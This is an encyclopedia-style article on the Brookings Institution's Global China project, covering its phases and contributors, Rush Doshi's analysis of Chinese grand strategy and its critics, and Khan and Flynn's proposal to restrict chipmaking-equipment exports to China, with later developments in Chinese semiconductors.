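# The Brookings Global China project on technology and AI competition

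## The project, its people and its picture of the competition

Global China is a research project of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, D.C. It began in 2019 as "Global China: Assessing China's Growing Role in the World". It studies what China does abroad: how it lends and builds, where its military operates, how it deals with other large powers, and what it makes and sells in fields such as computer chips, telecommunications and artificial intelligence (AI). American views of China were hardening when the project began. In 2005 an official in the George W. Bush administration hoped China would become a "responsible stakeholder" in world affairs. A dozen years later the Trump administration called it a "strategic competitor", as Chhabra, Doshi and colleagues recount in *Global China* (2021), the project's book. Strategic competition means a long rivalry between states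 for power and influence, short of war.

Brookings launched the project in May 2019 at an event with Senator Mark Warner on technological competition with China. Three scholars led it. Tarun Chhabra had worked on strategic planning at the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defence policy. Ryan Hass, a former diplomat, had handled China there under President Obama. Rush Doshi had written his doctorate on Chinese grand strategy, a state's plan for combining military, political and economic means to pursue its largest aims. *Rethinking US-China Competition* (Chhabra, Doshi and colleagues, 2019), published in June 2019, is a group interview with the three of them and the Yale scholar Mira Rapp-Hooper. At the end, Bruce Jones, who then ran Brookings' foreign policy programme, sets out the project's plans.

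The Ford Foundation supported the work. In October 2020 Suzanne Maloney, by then head of the foreign policy programme, opened Brookings' *Global China* webinar (2020). She said the project had released more than 70 research papers and 15 podcasts, and that its aim was "an empirical baseline" for understanding China's global role.

Hass explained in a Brookings podcast, *Global China Is Contesting the U.S.-Led Order* (2020), that the project's first aim was to establish what China was doing and where, and that he hoped a "prescriptive phase" would follow. But the papers were policy briefs, and many already told the American government what to do. Most of the authors were experts on the Middle East, Russia, the Pacific Islands or a particular technology rather than on China. Hass counted this as a strength because they could see China's actions from the receiving end. Doshi thought the next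 level of analysis would have to combine their kind of knowledge with expertise on China itself.

### Four phases and a separate initiative

Brookings divides the project into four phases. The first examined the implications of China's emergence as a global actor and produced the seventy-odd papers, which Brookings sorts under seven themes, including Chinese domestic politics, technology and global governance. The last batch, on global governance and norms, came out in October 2020, and *Global China* (Chhabra, Doshi and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as the "final installment". The book followed on 22 June 2021, with Emilie Kimball of Brookings as the fourth editor.

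Phase two turned to original policy proposals, and phase three to the trade-offs and second-order effects of American choices. Brookings' account of the phases doesn't date either one. *Is US security dependent on limiting China's economic growth*, a written debate Brookings held in autumn 2023, looks like phase-three work because its stated purpose was to examine "choices and trade-offs" without reaching a conclusion. Phase four began in early 2025, as a new American administration took office, and deals with how the two countries handle international crises. One of its essay series covers crisis management and another explains Chinese strategic concepts.

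The project is still running under a new name, *Assessing China*. The newest item Brookings lists for it dates from 17 November 2026, and Hass is among the contributors. The technology essays of 2020, the best-known part of the work on chips and AI, belong to the project's opening phase, and it has since moved on to other questions.

Doshi also directed Brookings' *China Strategy Initiative*, which had a narrower subject than Global China's study of Chinese activity around the world. Its researchers studied how Chinese grand strategy is formed and adjusted, and how the United States should respond. They traced the Communist Party's "lines, guidelines, and policies" over time to find out what plan, if any, lay behind China's actions.

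### The technology essays of April 2020

Brookings partnered with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University on the project's technology instalment. CSET's director, Jason Matheny, told Brookings' *Global China* webinar in May 2020 that his centre brought a large stream of translations, particularly from Chinese, and data on scientific publications, patents, investments and workforces. Chhabra, who held posts at both institutions, had led CSET's participation from the start.

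The instalment has twelve essays. Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn wrote on chips, Remco Zwetsloot on scientific talent, Elsa Kania on AI weapons, Sheena Chestnut Greitens on exported surveillance systems and Nicol Turner Lee on 5G networks. Andrew Imbrie and Ryan Fedasiuk examined how technology reaches China, including through scholarships, start-up competitions and investment. Imbrie said at the webinar that more than half of China's technology-related investments went to US allies and partners, so American rules alone could not cover them.

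The picture was mixed in the other subjects. Aaron Klein found China ahead in digital payments, where smartphones and QR codes had replaced the bank card, an American invention. He doubted that the system would catch on in the United States, because card rewards suit wealthier customers there. Scott Moore expected the United States to keep its lead in most of biotechnology. China had wanted the sector to make up roughly 4 per cent of its economy by 2020, about double the American share, but Moore told the webinar that it had got little for its money so far. Frank Rose proposed deterring Chinese anti-satellite weapons while talking to Beijing about debris and norms of behaviour in space. Tom Stefanick saw a chance that both countries would hold back from cyberattacks on power grids, since both had reason to fear them.

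In their introduction to *Global China*, Chhabra, Doshi and colleagues (2020) judged that the United States had long been the dominant technological power and that China had overtaken it, or was about to, in some areas, "particularly in the rapid deployment of certain technologies". They left open how to read China's record, since some analysts stressed the gap between five-year plans and their results, while others stressed the extraordinary progress overall. A single verdict was unlikely across twelve subjects and as many kinds of evidence.

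Many of the people involved had moved between research and government. Chhabra, Hass and Kimball had all served on the National Security Council staff. Tom Wheeler, who wrote on competition policy, had chaired the Federal Communications Commission, and Michael Brown was a serving Pentagon official when his essay came out. Chhabra and Doshi later left Brookings. These careers are weak evidence that the essays shaped American policy, because governments tend to hire people whose views they already share, and some of the ideas were older than the project. In 2018, Brown and colleagues at the Pentagon had called for tighter limits on Chinese investment. The Commerce Department had put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on its trade blacklist in 2019, almost a year before the technology essays came out.

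Legislators paid attention to the project. Warner and Adam Schiff, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, both endorsed the book. Schiff also gave the main speech at the October 2020 webinar, but he came to present the conclusions of a two-year review of American intelligence on China that his own committee had just finished. Showing that an essay changed a law or rule would require drafts of that law or rule, or statements from the officials who wrote them.

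### What kind of competition

The project's leaders disagreed about how useful it was to compare the competition to the Cold War. In the 2019 interview Jones called the phrase "new Cold War" unhelpful, because the American and Soviet economies had never been integrated as the American and Chinese ones are. Hass saw no proxy wars, no universal ideological struggle and no fear of surprise nuclear attack, and he worried that bad analogies lead to bad policy. Chhabra accepted that the differences were enormous but complained that people often cited them to accuse others of being too hostile to China. He said the Cold War had included fierce debates and several changes of course, and that it offered lessons on how a country mobilises for a long contest. Doshi preferred a comparison with the rivalry between Britain and Germany around 1900, when the two were also close trading partners.

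Chhabra and Hass also disagreed about the threat from China's political model. Chhabra thought that an authoritarian China with big data and AI was in some ways a greater threat than the Soviet Union had been, because digital surveillance could make dictatorship far more secure and China was exporting the tools. Hass doubted that other countries found the Chinese model attractive, and noted that even Taiwan and Singapore, with their ethnic Chinese majorities, did not. Doshi partly agreed with both, saying that many governments had no interest in China's system but were keen to get its surveillance equipment. His distinction seems more useful, since a country can buy cameras without adopting an ideology. An interview could not establish whether the cameras then weaken that country's democracy.

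The same conversation turned to decoupling, the loosening of trade, investment and supply links between the two economies. Chhabra called some of it inevitable, above all in sensitive areas such as telecommunications, because the two countries depended on each other far more than they trusted each other. He argued that China was already decoupling and that its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, was in part a blueprint for doing so. He wanted an orderly process, with allies building supply chains together, and he criticised the Trump administration for tying the security case against Huawei to a trade war. Doshi returned to his own analogy to warn that British tariffs on German goods had pushed some third countries closer to Germany.

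In Brookings' *Preparing the United States for the superpower marathon with China*, Brown, Eric Chewning and Pavneet Singh described the competition as a marathon, and the image stuck. They wrote that the economic and technological race would likely last for generations and that the United States must "compete with rather than contain China". They called for more federal money for basic research, more scientists and engineers, a single economic strategy across government, and longer time horizons in business and finance.

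Brown argued at the May 2020 webinar that containment had worked against the Soviet Union because the United States began it with 75 per cent of the world's output (a rather high figure) and a rival in ruins. China, he said, was already the second-largest economy and the largest trading partner of dozens of countries, and America's allies had not agreed on what to do about it. He was hardest on American business, where he said quarterly earnings, share buybacks and short tenures for chief executives discouraged the patient investment that a long competition needs. He suggested using the tax system to reward long-term research and perhaps to penalise some short-term deals.

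It is less clear how much "compete, not contain" rules out. Brown thought export controls, which ban the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it, were necessary, though he said no one wins a technology race with defensive measures. Khan and Flynn, in the same instalment, wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to slow or even halt China's progress towards advanced chips. These views are compatible if the controls cover a narrow set of goods. But Brown also said the United States should not aim to thwart China's rise, while Khan and Flynn wanted to keep China dependent on others in this one industry. Chhabra and colleagues introduced the two essays together and did not say where competition ends and containment begins.

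In the October 2020 podcast, Doshi divided technology policy into a defensive side, which protects American advantages, and an offensive side, which rebuilds the research and talent behind them. He thought the Trump administration had attended to the defensive side and neglected the offensive one. The two can also conflict. He noted that most Chinese doctoral students in American computer science and electrical engineering want to stay, so visa limits meant to protect technology can deprive the country of the people who develop it.

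In *Digital Competition with China Starts with Competition at Home*, Wheeler (2020) accused the largest American technology companies of using China as an excuse to escape regulation. A press photograph of Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing showed that he was prepared to answer calls to break up Facebook by saying that it would strengthen Chinese companies. T-Mobile and Sprint promoted their merger, which cut the number of national mobile networks from four to three, as a way to keep up with China in 5G, though China had just raised its number of 5G licences from three to four. Wheeler disclosed that he had rejected a similar merger when he ran the Federal Communications Commission. He also pointed out that the supposed national champions had large interests in China, from Apple's factories to Amazon's cloud business.

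Wheeler reasoned that China, with its far larger population, would probably always collect more data, so the United States had to win on invention, and that inventors needed the data a few companies kept to themselves. Unlike coal, data is not used up when a firm uses it. He therefore wanted Congress to make the companies share it, to "break them open" rather than "break them up". His precedent was the telephone monopoly AT&T, which settled an antitrust case in 1956 by licensing some 8,600 patents free of charge. Over the next five years, new patents in the fields concerned rose by 25 per cent compared with similar fields where nothing had opened up.

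The precedent is good evidence that access helps newcomers. It is weaker evidence for Wheeler's remedy, because a patent describes a device, while much of the data he wanted shared describes people. He asked that the sharing protect privacy, which was not a requirement in 1956.

The contributors also disagreed about whether China was following a coherent long-term strategy. Brown was willing to take Xi Jinping's speeches "basically at face value". Jones, in the 2019 interview, found Chinese decision-making too fractious to support the idea of a coherent strategy. Rapp-Hooper cited research showing that rising powers often act opportunistically, and she suspected that China's leaders had not yet settled some of the biggest questions, such as whether American forces would have to leave Asia altogether. Doshi replied that coherence is a matter of degree. He saw a "strategic spine" in China's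 conduct in East Asia but was less certain about Latin America or the Middle East. Two years later, in *The Long Game*, he used Communist Party documents to argue that the strategy was global.

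## Doshi's reading of Communist Party documents

*The Long Game* is based on Communist Party texts that Doshi collected over several years. In the book's introduction, which Brookings published as *The long game* (Doshi, 2021), he says these include memoirs, biographies and daily records of senior officials. He found them in libraries, in bookshops in Taiwan and Hong Kong and on Chinese shopping sites, and digitised them. He concedes that no single document sets out China's grand strategy, so he had to piece it together from many.

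The Party uses fixed phrases in a fixed order of importance, which helped Doshi. The "line" ranks first, then the "guideline", then the "policy". Each phrase records an agreement among the leaders, so when the wording changes, Doshi looks for a change of strategy. He also ranks documents by authority, and Oriana Skylar Mastro, a Stanford specialist on the Chinese military, notes in *China's Grand Strategy* (2022) that an appendix to his book sorts them into five types. The rule of thumb, as Peter Mattis, another China analyst, puts it in *A Thorough Explanation of China's Long-Term Strategy* (2021), is to start with the documents that needed the most coordination across the Party bureaucracy and work down. A closed-door speech to Party members therefore counts for more than a public speech to foreigners.

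Doshi thinks a state has a grand strategy only if its coordination is deliberate and follows a theory of how the state can reach its aims, and that most great powers have no such strategy. To show that China has one, he requires evidence of concepts in authoritative texts, capabilities in national security institutions, and conduct that fits the concepts. An aggressive speech or a new warship would not be enough on its own. By capabilities he mainly means the power to make separate parts of a government work together, which he thinks the Party's centralised structure provides.

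Doshi took the problem from Eyre Crowe, a British diplomat who asked in 1907 whether Germany's foreign policy followed a design or was merely confused. Crowe leaned towards a design. Doshi admits that opinion is still split over whether Crowe was right, which is a reason to be cautious about judgments of this kind.

### Blunting, building and expanding

Doshi uses "order" to mean the arrangement by which a leading state gets others to comply, through coercion, inducements and legitimacy. A rising power can weaken the leader's control over other states, which he calls blunting, or establish its own, which he calls building. He argues that China blunted American order in Asia, then built its own there, and has now begun to do both worldwide. Each change followed a shock to Chinese leaders' view of American power.

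Blunting lasted from 1989 to 2008. The Tiananmen Square protests and massacre, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse led China's leaders to see the United States as their main adversary instead of a partner against Moscow. The Party's guideline was to "hide capabilities and bide time". China joined regional bodies such as Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation and slowed their work, because its leaders feared Washington would use them to organise Asia against China. It also sought permanent trading rights so that Congress could no longer threaten to take them away.

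The 2008 financial crisis then persuaded Chinese leaders that the United States was weakening. In 2009 Hu Jintao told China's ambassadors that the international balance had changed and that China should "actively accomplish something", as Charles Dunst recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Review of Rush Doshi's "The Long Game"*. China launched the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of lending and construction abroad, and put economic pressure on its neighbours.

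Doshi dates China's turn to global expansion from 2016, when Britain voted to leave the European Union and the United States elected Donald Trump, and says the West's poor response to COVID-19 later reinforced it. *Great Changes Unseen in a Century* (2021), an excerpt from his book, traces the key phrase in its title from a 2009 think-tank essay to an article by the senior diplomat Yang Jiechi, a week before Trump's inauguration, and then to a speech by Xi in late 2017. In Doshi's reading, China now wants to lead international institutions, dominate new technologies and station forces around the world, and to replace the United States as the leading state by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic.

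Doshi's account of the Chinese navy shows how he matches texts to behaviour. After the Gulf War, authoritative writers worried that China's forces looked much like the Iraqi ones the Americans had just destroyed. The leadership resolved to "catch up in some areas and not others" and to build "whatever the enemy fears". China therefore put off aircraft carriers, which were expensive and easy to sink. It built the world's largest submarine fleet and stock of naval mines, and the first ballistic missile designed to hit ships. These weapons could keep the US Navy away from China's coast but were of little use for controlling distant seas. After 2008, when the tone of the texts became more confident, China invested in carriers, marines and overseas bases.

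Mastro agrees that China concentrated on keeping American forces out, but she thinks Doshi's selection of weapons is too neat. Between 2000 and 2010 China's destroyers grew in number while its submarines declined, and it also invested in air defence and anti-satellite weapons. Doshi also does not explain why China did not enlarge its nuclear arsenal, which could have served the same purpose. Her objection weakens his list of weapons more than his argument. China's delay in acquiring aircraft carriers is still his best evidence, since a rising power seeking prestige might have bought them early, and the Party texts give a reason for waiting.

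### Regional or global aims

Mastro finds the account of blunting and building well argued but disputes the third strategy. She thinks much of what China does around the world could serve limited goals in Asia, and China still rejects alliances and overseas military interventions. In many internal debates, Chinese strategists treat America's foreign bases as a problem for China rather than a model to copy. Doshi acknowledges that China's approach to bases is "dramatically lighter" than the American one.

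Mattis, by contrast, thinks that China's ambitions were global well before 2016 and that Doshi missed this because he didn't follow his own ranking of sources. Doshi treats the "community of common destiny", a phrase Chinese diplomats favour, as mainly an Asian idea, but a government white paper he cites for its meaning applied it to the whole world. Hu had already used it in that sense. Mattis also points out that China tried to alter the Universal Declaration of Human Rights before a 1993 conference in Vienna, when it was supposedly biding its time.

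Both reviews weaken the case for Doshi's dates for the three strategies. Mastro adds that China helped to found regional organisations in 2000, 2001 and 2004, years before Doshi says the building strategy began. Doshi answers that China gave those bodies less institutional weight than it later gave the infrastructure bank. That is reasonable, but it makes the boundary between the periods a matter of degree. The texts could also support the looser account Mastro prefers, in which China gathered power to give itself more freedom to act and decided along the way how to use it.

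Some of the disagreement comes from who is speaking. In the speeches Doshi quotes, Xi says that the world balance is becoming more even, that the trend is irreversible and that "time and momentum are on our side". Doshi acknowledges that Xi is often indirect about American decline and that scholars and semi-official writers are much more candid. Zhang Yunling, a senior academic who has advised the foreign ministry, expected China to rank first in overall strength by about 2050. Ren Jingjing, in an essay the central government commissioned, gave dates by which China might pass the United States in output, research spending and military spending. The state news agency Xinhua predicted in a 2017 editorial that China would return to "the top of the world".

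This is strong evidence that influential people in China expected the United States to decline, but weaker evidence of a plan to replace it, because a country can expect to become the largest power without wanting its predecessor's global role. In *What Biden's Top China Theorist Gets Wrong* (2021), Ethan Paul of the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of American military commitments abroad, similarly argues that Xi's talk of approaching the centre of the world stage does not show that China wants to be the sole superpower. Paul accepts the rest of Doshi's framework, including the claim that China has spent decades reducing its exposure to American power.

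### What officials say at home and abroad

At the Brookings event for the book in August 2021, Jude Blanchette of the Center for Strategic and International Studies questioned Doshi's method. He said there are so many Party documents that choosing which to stress is subjective, and that Xi sometimes tells foreigners one thing and the Party another. Jackie Deal of the Foreign Policy Research Institute replied that these problems were why Doshi ranked his sources.

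In the Brookings study *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (2021), Doshi, Emily de La Bruyère, Nathan Picarsic and John Ferguson had already compared what Chinese officials and companies said about telecommunications at home with what they said abroad. Abroad, they praised free markets, openness and interdependence, and asked other countries to treat Huawei like any private company. At home, they stressed the limits of markets and the danger of relying on foreign technology. Chinese writers also described commercial networks as instruments of power, and said technical standards, the shared specifications that let products work together, could make that power last.

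The phrase "cyber great power" appears in the title of almost every major speech Xi has given on the subject to a domestic audience since 2014. Doshi and colleagues found that foreign ministry spokespeople had used it once in six years, and inferred that officials were deliberately playing down the ambition abroad. They also showed that Xi was warning about foreign control of core technology years before the Trump administration's trade war and its sanctions on Huawei.

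So the drive for self-reliance was not just a reaction to Trump, but the study is less conclusive about motive. Xi adopted the slogan a year after Edward Snowden revealed how American intelligence collected data from commercial networks, and a government frightened by those disclosures might have said much the same at home. Most governments also use friendlier language when promoting their companies' goods abroad than in security debates. Comparing what China says at home and abroad gives good reason to distrust Huawei's sales pitch, but it is weaker evidence of what China would do with the networks.

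David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan drew the opposite conclusion from a much larger body of text. *What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025), published in *International Security*, draws on 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi. They used computer-assisted analysis to track three phrases: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". They concluded that China is a status quo power that cares mostly about regime survival, borders, sovereignty and foreign trade. They name Doshi among the scholars whose view they reject.

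Much of their evidence comes from *People's Daily* and *Qiushi*, which the Party publishes for its own members and the Chinese public, so it would be too easy to dismiss it as propaganda for foreigners. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter essay in their defence, argues that analysts who believe every hawkish statement and discount every peaceful one are discarding half the evidence. A message that schools and news programmes repeat to 1.4 billion people also becomes hard for the government to contradict. One reader answered that empires have rarely called themselves empires, so official language would probably look the same whether or not China wanted hegemony.

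The journal printed four letters in reply under the heading *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026). Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall objected that counting how often Chinese writers name the United States misses the euphemisms they usually prefer. This objection is central to the dispute because Doshi's reading depends on euphemisms. For instance, he takes "the international balance of forces" to mean China's power relative to America's. In a separate letter, Jamie Gruffydd-Jones wrote that the data show "what China says it wants", and that even the beliefs a government teaches its citizens may not be its own.

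Doshi's letter also attacked the method Kang and his co-authors used. In *We want to know what China wants*, published in Pearls and Irritations, Minran Liu of the University of Queensland discusses the critics' charge that the team chose evidence selectively and treated missing evidence as proof of absence. Liu thinks the criticism is important but asks those who believe China seeks to expand what evidence would change their minds.

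Gruffydd-Jones's objection applies to Doshi too, though with less force, because memoirs and internal speeches are better evidence of private belief than newspapers are, and Doshi checks them against what China bought, built and joined. This check works well for the 1990s, where weapons and trade deals can confirm the texts, but most of the behaviour that could confirm a goal set for 2049 has yet to happen. A writer in *China Leadership Monitor* takes a middle position, arguing that China wants to revise the liberal political rules of the present order and keep the parts that benefit it, and that nobody knows whether it will take on the burdens of leading.

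### The fourth industrial revolution

Doshi applied his reading of the texts to technology policy in testimony to a Senate commerce subcommittee on 30 July 2020. His written statement began with history as Party writers tell it. In their account, Britain seized the first industrial revolution and gained an empire, and the United States took the lead in the second and kept it in the third. A fourth has now begun in fields such as AI, and if the pattern holds, the country that leads in these technologies will lead the world. China's leaders believe that their country has four advantages in this revolution.

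Xi said in 2018 that each round of "disruptive technological innovation" had shaped history, and that the next ten years would be decisive. He listed AI first among the new technologies, followed by big data, quantum information and biotechnology, and saw a chance for China to leap ahead. Many Western politicians were saying similar things, and the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" came from the World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings.

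A commentary on the website of *Study Times*, the journal of the Central Party School, made the bolder claim that industrial revolutions decide which country dominates the world. It was published about two months after Xi's speech, apparently under a pseudonym. The professors Doshi quotes were also blunter than Xi. Jin Canrong of Renmin University forecast that China and the United States would compete for the fourth industrial revolution, and Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called science and technology the main battlefield of great-power competition.

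In his written testimony, Doshi told the senators that Party officials were generally guarded about surpassing the United States and that commentators and think tanks went further. His five-minute oral summary, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The China Challenge* (2023), was less careful and attributed the whole historical argument to "party texts". That argument does have some official support. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese Discourse Power* (2022) quotes a Chinese government official who wrote, in the same month as the hearing, that technological change had repeatedly altered the global power structure and that the digital economy gave China a chance to move first.

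The first of the four advantages was research funding. China's overall spending on research and development was about equal to America's, although its economy was smaller, and one estimate put its quantum spending at more than ten times the American figure. The second was a political system that could direct industry. China had approved a $1.4 trillion plan for 5G networks, smart cities and smart manufacturing, and expected to increase its 5G towers from about 200,000 to more than half a million within the year. The third was manufacturing. Chinese scholars thought American inventions were of limited use to America because it needed China's factories to make them. The fourth was an organised effort to set technical standards.

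Most of these figures show what China spent and planned rather than what it achieved, and Doshi himself said that its hundred-odd science and technology plans had met with "varying degrees of success". His evidence on manufacturing was firmer because it described what companies were doing. Only about 11 per cent of the European Chamber of Commerce's members in China were considering a move elsewhere, even during a pandemic and a trade war, largely because their suppliers were in China.

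Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the history. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through the whole economy helps a country pull ahead much more than inventing it first or dominating a new industry. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States became the leading economy because it had more engineers and workshops able to use new machinery. Japan did very well in electronics in the 1980s but never overtook the United States. Ding therefore looks at how many ordinary firms and workers can use AI, and thinks China is weaker at this than its research output suggests.

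Ding's argument weakens the claim that winning the race for new technology leads to world leadership. It also makes Xi's decisive decade look short, since such technologies usually take several decades to spread. But Doshi was also talking about putting technology to use, through factories, 5G towers and smart manufacturing, and Chhabra and colleagues had singled out rapid deployment as China's greatest strength. Ding and Doshi disagree most over whether a state can bring about wide adoption by building the infrastructure for it, since a factory also needs people who can use a 5G network.

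### Doshi's advice and his later views

In his testimony, Doshi asked Congress to audit American supply chains, require a national competitiveness strategy every four years and admit more skilled immigrants. He also wanted far more federal research money, although his statement calls for a fourfold increase in one sentence and a doubling or tripling a few lines later. Like Wheeler, he distrusted national champions. If a country's only company in an important industry chooses the wrong technology, the country loses its place in that industry, whereas several competitors will try several technologies.

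In *The Long Game*, Doshi recommended turning China's own blunting strategy against it, at lower cost than China spends on building its power. The United States would invest in missiles, drones and small bases, and help countries around China to do the same. It would join Chinese-led institutions to dilute China's influence in them, and help journalists investigate corrupt Chinese projects. It would also repair its own alliances and economy. Dunst found most of this sensible but doubted that Indonesia, Malaysia or the Philippines would risk their trade with China by accepting such weapons. Paul thought it contradictory for Doshi to propose obstructing China, since China had built its own institutions partly because it feared obstruction by Washington. If China's leaders respond to perceived threats in the way the book describes, following its advice could well provoke more of the behaviour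 it aims to stop.

After serving on President Biden's National Security Council staff, Doshi returned to the subject in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article with Kurt Campbell, a veteran American diplomat. "Underestimating China" rejected the popular idea that Chinese power had peaked. It called for "allied scale", in which the United States would combine its strength with its allies' to offset the advantages of China's size. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology and policy, interviewed him about it at length. An earlier form of the idea appears in his 2020 testimony, where he noted that Japan, Germany, South Korea, India, France and Britain together spent more on research than either the United States or China.

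Scobell and He (2026) welcomed the article as a timely corrective to overconfidence in Washington. They also complained that the wider American debate was obsessed with China's capabilities and paid too little attention to its intentions. In *The Long Game*, Doshi tried to determine those intentions from Party documents. The case for allied scale depends much less on those documents, because the United States would find it hard to match a country of China's size on its own, whatever China's leaders wanted.

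## Industry and workforce data on chips and talent

Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, used data on factories and machinery to argue that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands could keep China reliant on imports of the most advanced computer chips.

The chip data begin with transistor size, measured in nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre. Smaller transistors make a chip faster and cheaper to run, and AI, surveillance systems and modern weapons depend on such chips. These chips are so expensive to make that most companies have dropped out. In 2019, 94 companies made or planned to make chips of 180 nm or smaller. Only 12 had reached 16 nm, and only three had reached 5 nm or planned to: TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. A leading chip factory, or fab, cost more than $10 billion.

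Machines account for up to 80 per cent of that cost, though the American industry association puts the figure at 57 per cent. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands held over 90 per cent of the equipment market, and China about 2 per cent. Lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon, were the hardest to replace. Only the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Nikon sold ones that could make chips of 90 nm or below in quantity, and only ASML made the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that the most advanced chips require.

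Chinese subsidies had done little to change this. Between 2014 and 2018, state support equalled more than 40 per cent of revenue at SMIC, China's top chipmaker, against 1 to 3 per cent at TSMC, Samsung and Intel. But by 2017 one of the main state funds had put 65 per cent of its money into fabs, which were full of foreign machines, and only 8 per cent into equipment and materials.

Khan and Flynn therefore wanted the three governments to stop licensing sales to China of lithography machines that can make chips at 45 nm or below, and to refuse licenses by default for other machines their countries dominated. Under their proposal, China could still buy finished chips for ordinary commercial use, but not for its military or surveillance agencies. As long as China bought chips instead of making its own, the sellers could attach conditions to them.

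### How the model works

Khan and Flynn first measured capacity by counting wafers, the silicon discs on which fabs print chips. Chinese firms had 15.2 per cent of the world total. They then adjusted for quality by counting the transistors on those wafers, which gives advanced fabs more weight. If a transistor's length and width both halve, four times as many fit on the same disc. China mostly made older chips with large transistors, so its share by transistor count was only 3 per cent. Taiwan's share was 17.4 per cent by wafer count and 42.8 per cent by transistor count.

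| China's share of world capacity | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned fabs, wafers | 15.2% | 10.6% |
| Chinese-owned fabs, transistors | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| All fabs in China, wafers (foreign-owned fabs exempt) | 22.6% | 18.0% |
| All fabs in China, transistors (foreign-owned fabs exempt) | 6.1% | 3.3% |

Chinese firms would lose about 30 per cent of their wafers but 93 per cent of their transistors, because the controls would close their newer fabs and leave the old ones running. TSMC, Samsung and other foreign companies also had fabs in China, and exempting them, as in the lower rows, would leave the country with slightly more quality-adjusted capacity than Chinese firms had to begin with. Khan and Flynn called the exemption a difficult choice. One option they gave was to let the foreign fabs keep operating but not upgrade or expand.

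The calculation removes every Chinese-owned fab capable of 45 nm or below and keeps the world total fixed. Its most important assumption is that demand for chips does not depend on where they are made, so fabs elsewhere would expand to replace what China lost. This assumption also supports the essay's claim that equipment makers would lose little revenue in the long run, since they could sell the same machines to other customers. That claim is too optimistic, because Khan and Flynn also say that China's subsidised fabs had grown faster than the market, and nobody would need to replace the surplus.

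The model also assumes that China's existing machines would wear out and that Chinese firms could not maintain them without foreign help. The main precedent is Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker that halted operations after the United States put export controls on it in 2018 and foreign technicians left. But Jinhua was still installing its machines at the time, and a chip factory that has run for years has more experience.

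The data also have flaws. Khan and Flynn assumed each site made only its smallest transistors, even if those were only planned, and they acknowledged that much of SMIC's 14 nm capacity was "aspirational". More seriously, the "after" figures are undated and leave out any progress Chinese equipment makers might make while the old machines wear out.

### What governments did instead

The Biden administration's rules of October 2022 restricted both equipment and advanced chips. Nordin (2023) describes them as a shift from the Trump administration's erratic treatment of individual Chinese companies to restrictions on the whole supply chain, including allied exports. For logic chips, which perform calculations, the equipment rules applied to fabs working at about 16 nm or below, a much narrower range than the essay's 45 nm threshold. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own licensing rules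 in 2023. The Dutch rules covered ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which shine deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a layer of water, but at first left out older models that could also make chips below 45 nm.

Khan and Flynn had warned in a note that controls on chips "may be inadvisable" until controls on equipment had reduced China's capacity, because Chinese buyers would otherwise turn to Chinese fabs. Washington restricted both at once, and its equipment rules left China's fabs more room to grow than the proposal would have. No government has tried the proposal in full, so the fall to 0.2 per cent remains an untested forecast. Their sequence also had a drawback, because China could have bought as many AI chips as it could pay for during the years its existing machines kept working.

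CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* again proposed keeping China reliant on imported chips, this time alongside measures to promote the industry in the United States and allied countries. Congress later adopted part of that approach. The Atlantic Council's *US China Semiconductor Standoff* (2023) notes that Congress passed subsidies for American chipmaking in August 2022, two months before the October rules.

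The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2023) argued that the United States should keep China dependent on American technology and withhold it when necessary. The government had moved the other way in September 2022, when Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, replaced the old goal of staying a couple of generations ahead with "as large of a lead as possible". In an earlier commentary, CNAS (2023) called this a bet that China could not develop equivalent technology on its own, and considered it safe in the short term but much riskier in the long term, especially if allies did not adopt similar controls.

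### Chinese chipmaking in late 2026

Khan and Flynn predicted that without EUV machines Chinese fabs would not get beyond 7 nm "for the foreseeable future". Six years later this still holds. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports on a teardown of Huawei's flagship phone processor. SMIC made the processor with its N+3 process, which packs transistors more densely than before but still belongs to the 7 nm class and is much less efficient than foreign rivals. TSMC has moved on to 2 nm. (These numbers now name generations of technology and don't match any physical dimension.) The forecast depended on a Dutch ban on EUV sales that was already in place when the essay came out, so the forecast's success is poor evidence for the wider controls they proposed.

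SMIC's fabs ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and its revenue passed $3 billion for the first time, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Revenue is a poor guide to SMIC's output of advanced chips, though, because it also includes sales of older chips and the company was raising its prices. Liang and Li (2026) say in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that the shortage of 7 nm production is a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, than any weakness in Chinese chip design.

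The essay called China's prospects for a fully home-grown equipment industry "bleak". That looks too pessimistic for some machines and about right for lithography. Chinese companies have done well in etching and deposition, which remove and add thin layers of material. But James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese lithography output at five machines a year, compared with 130 from ASML.

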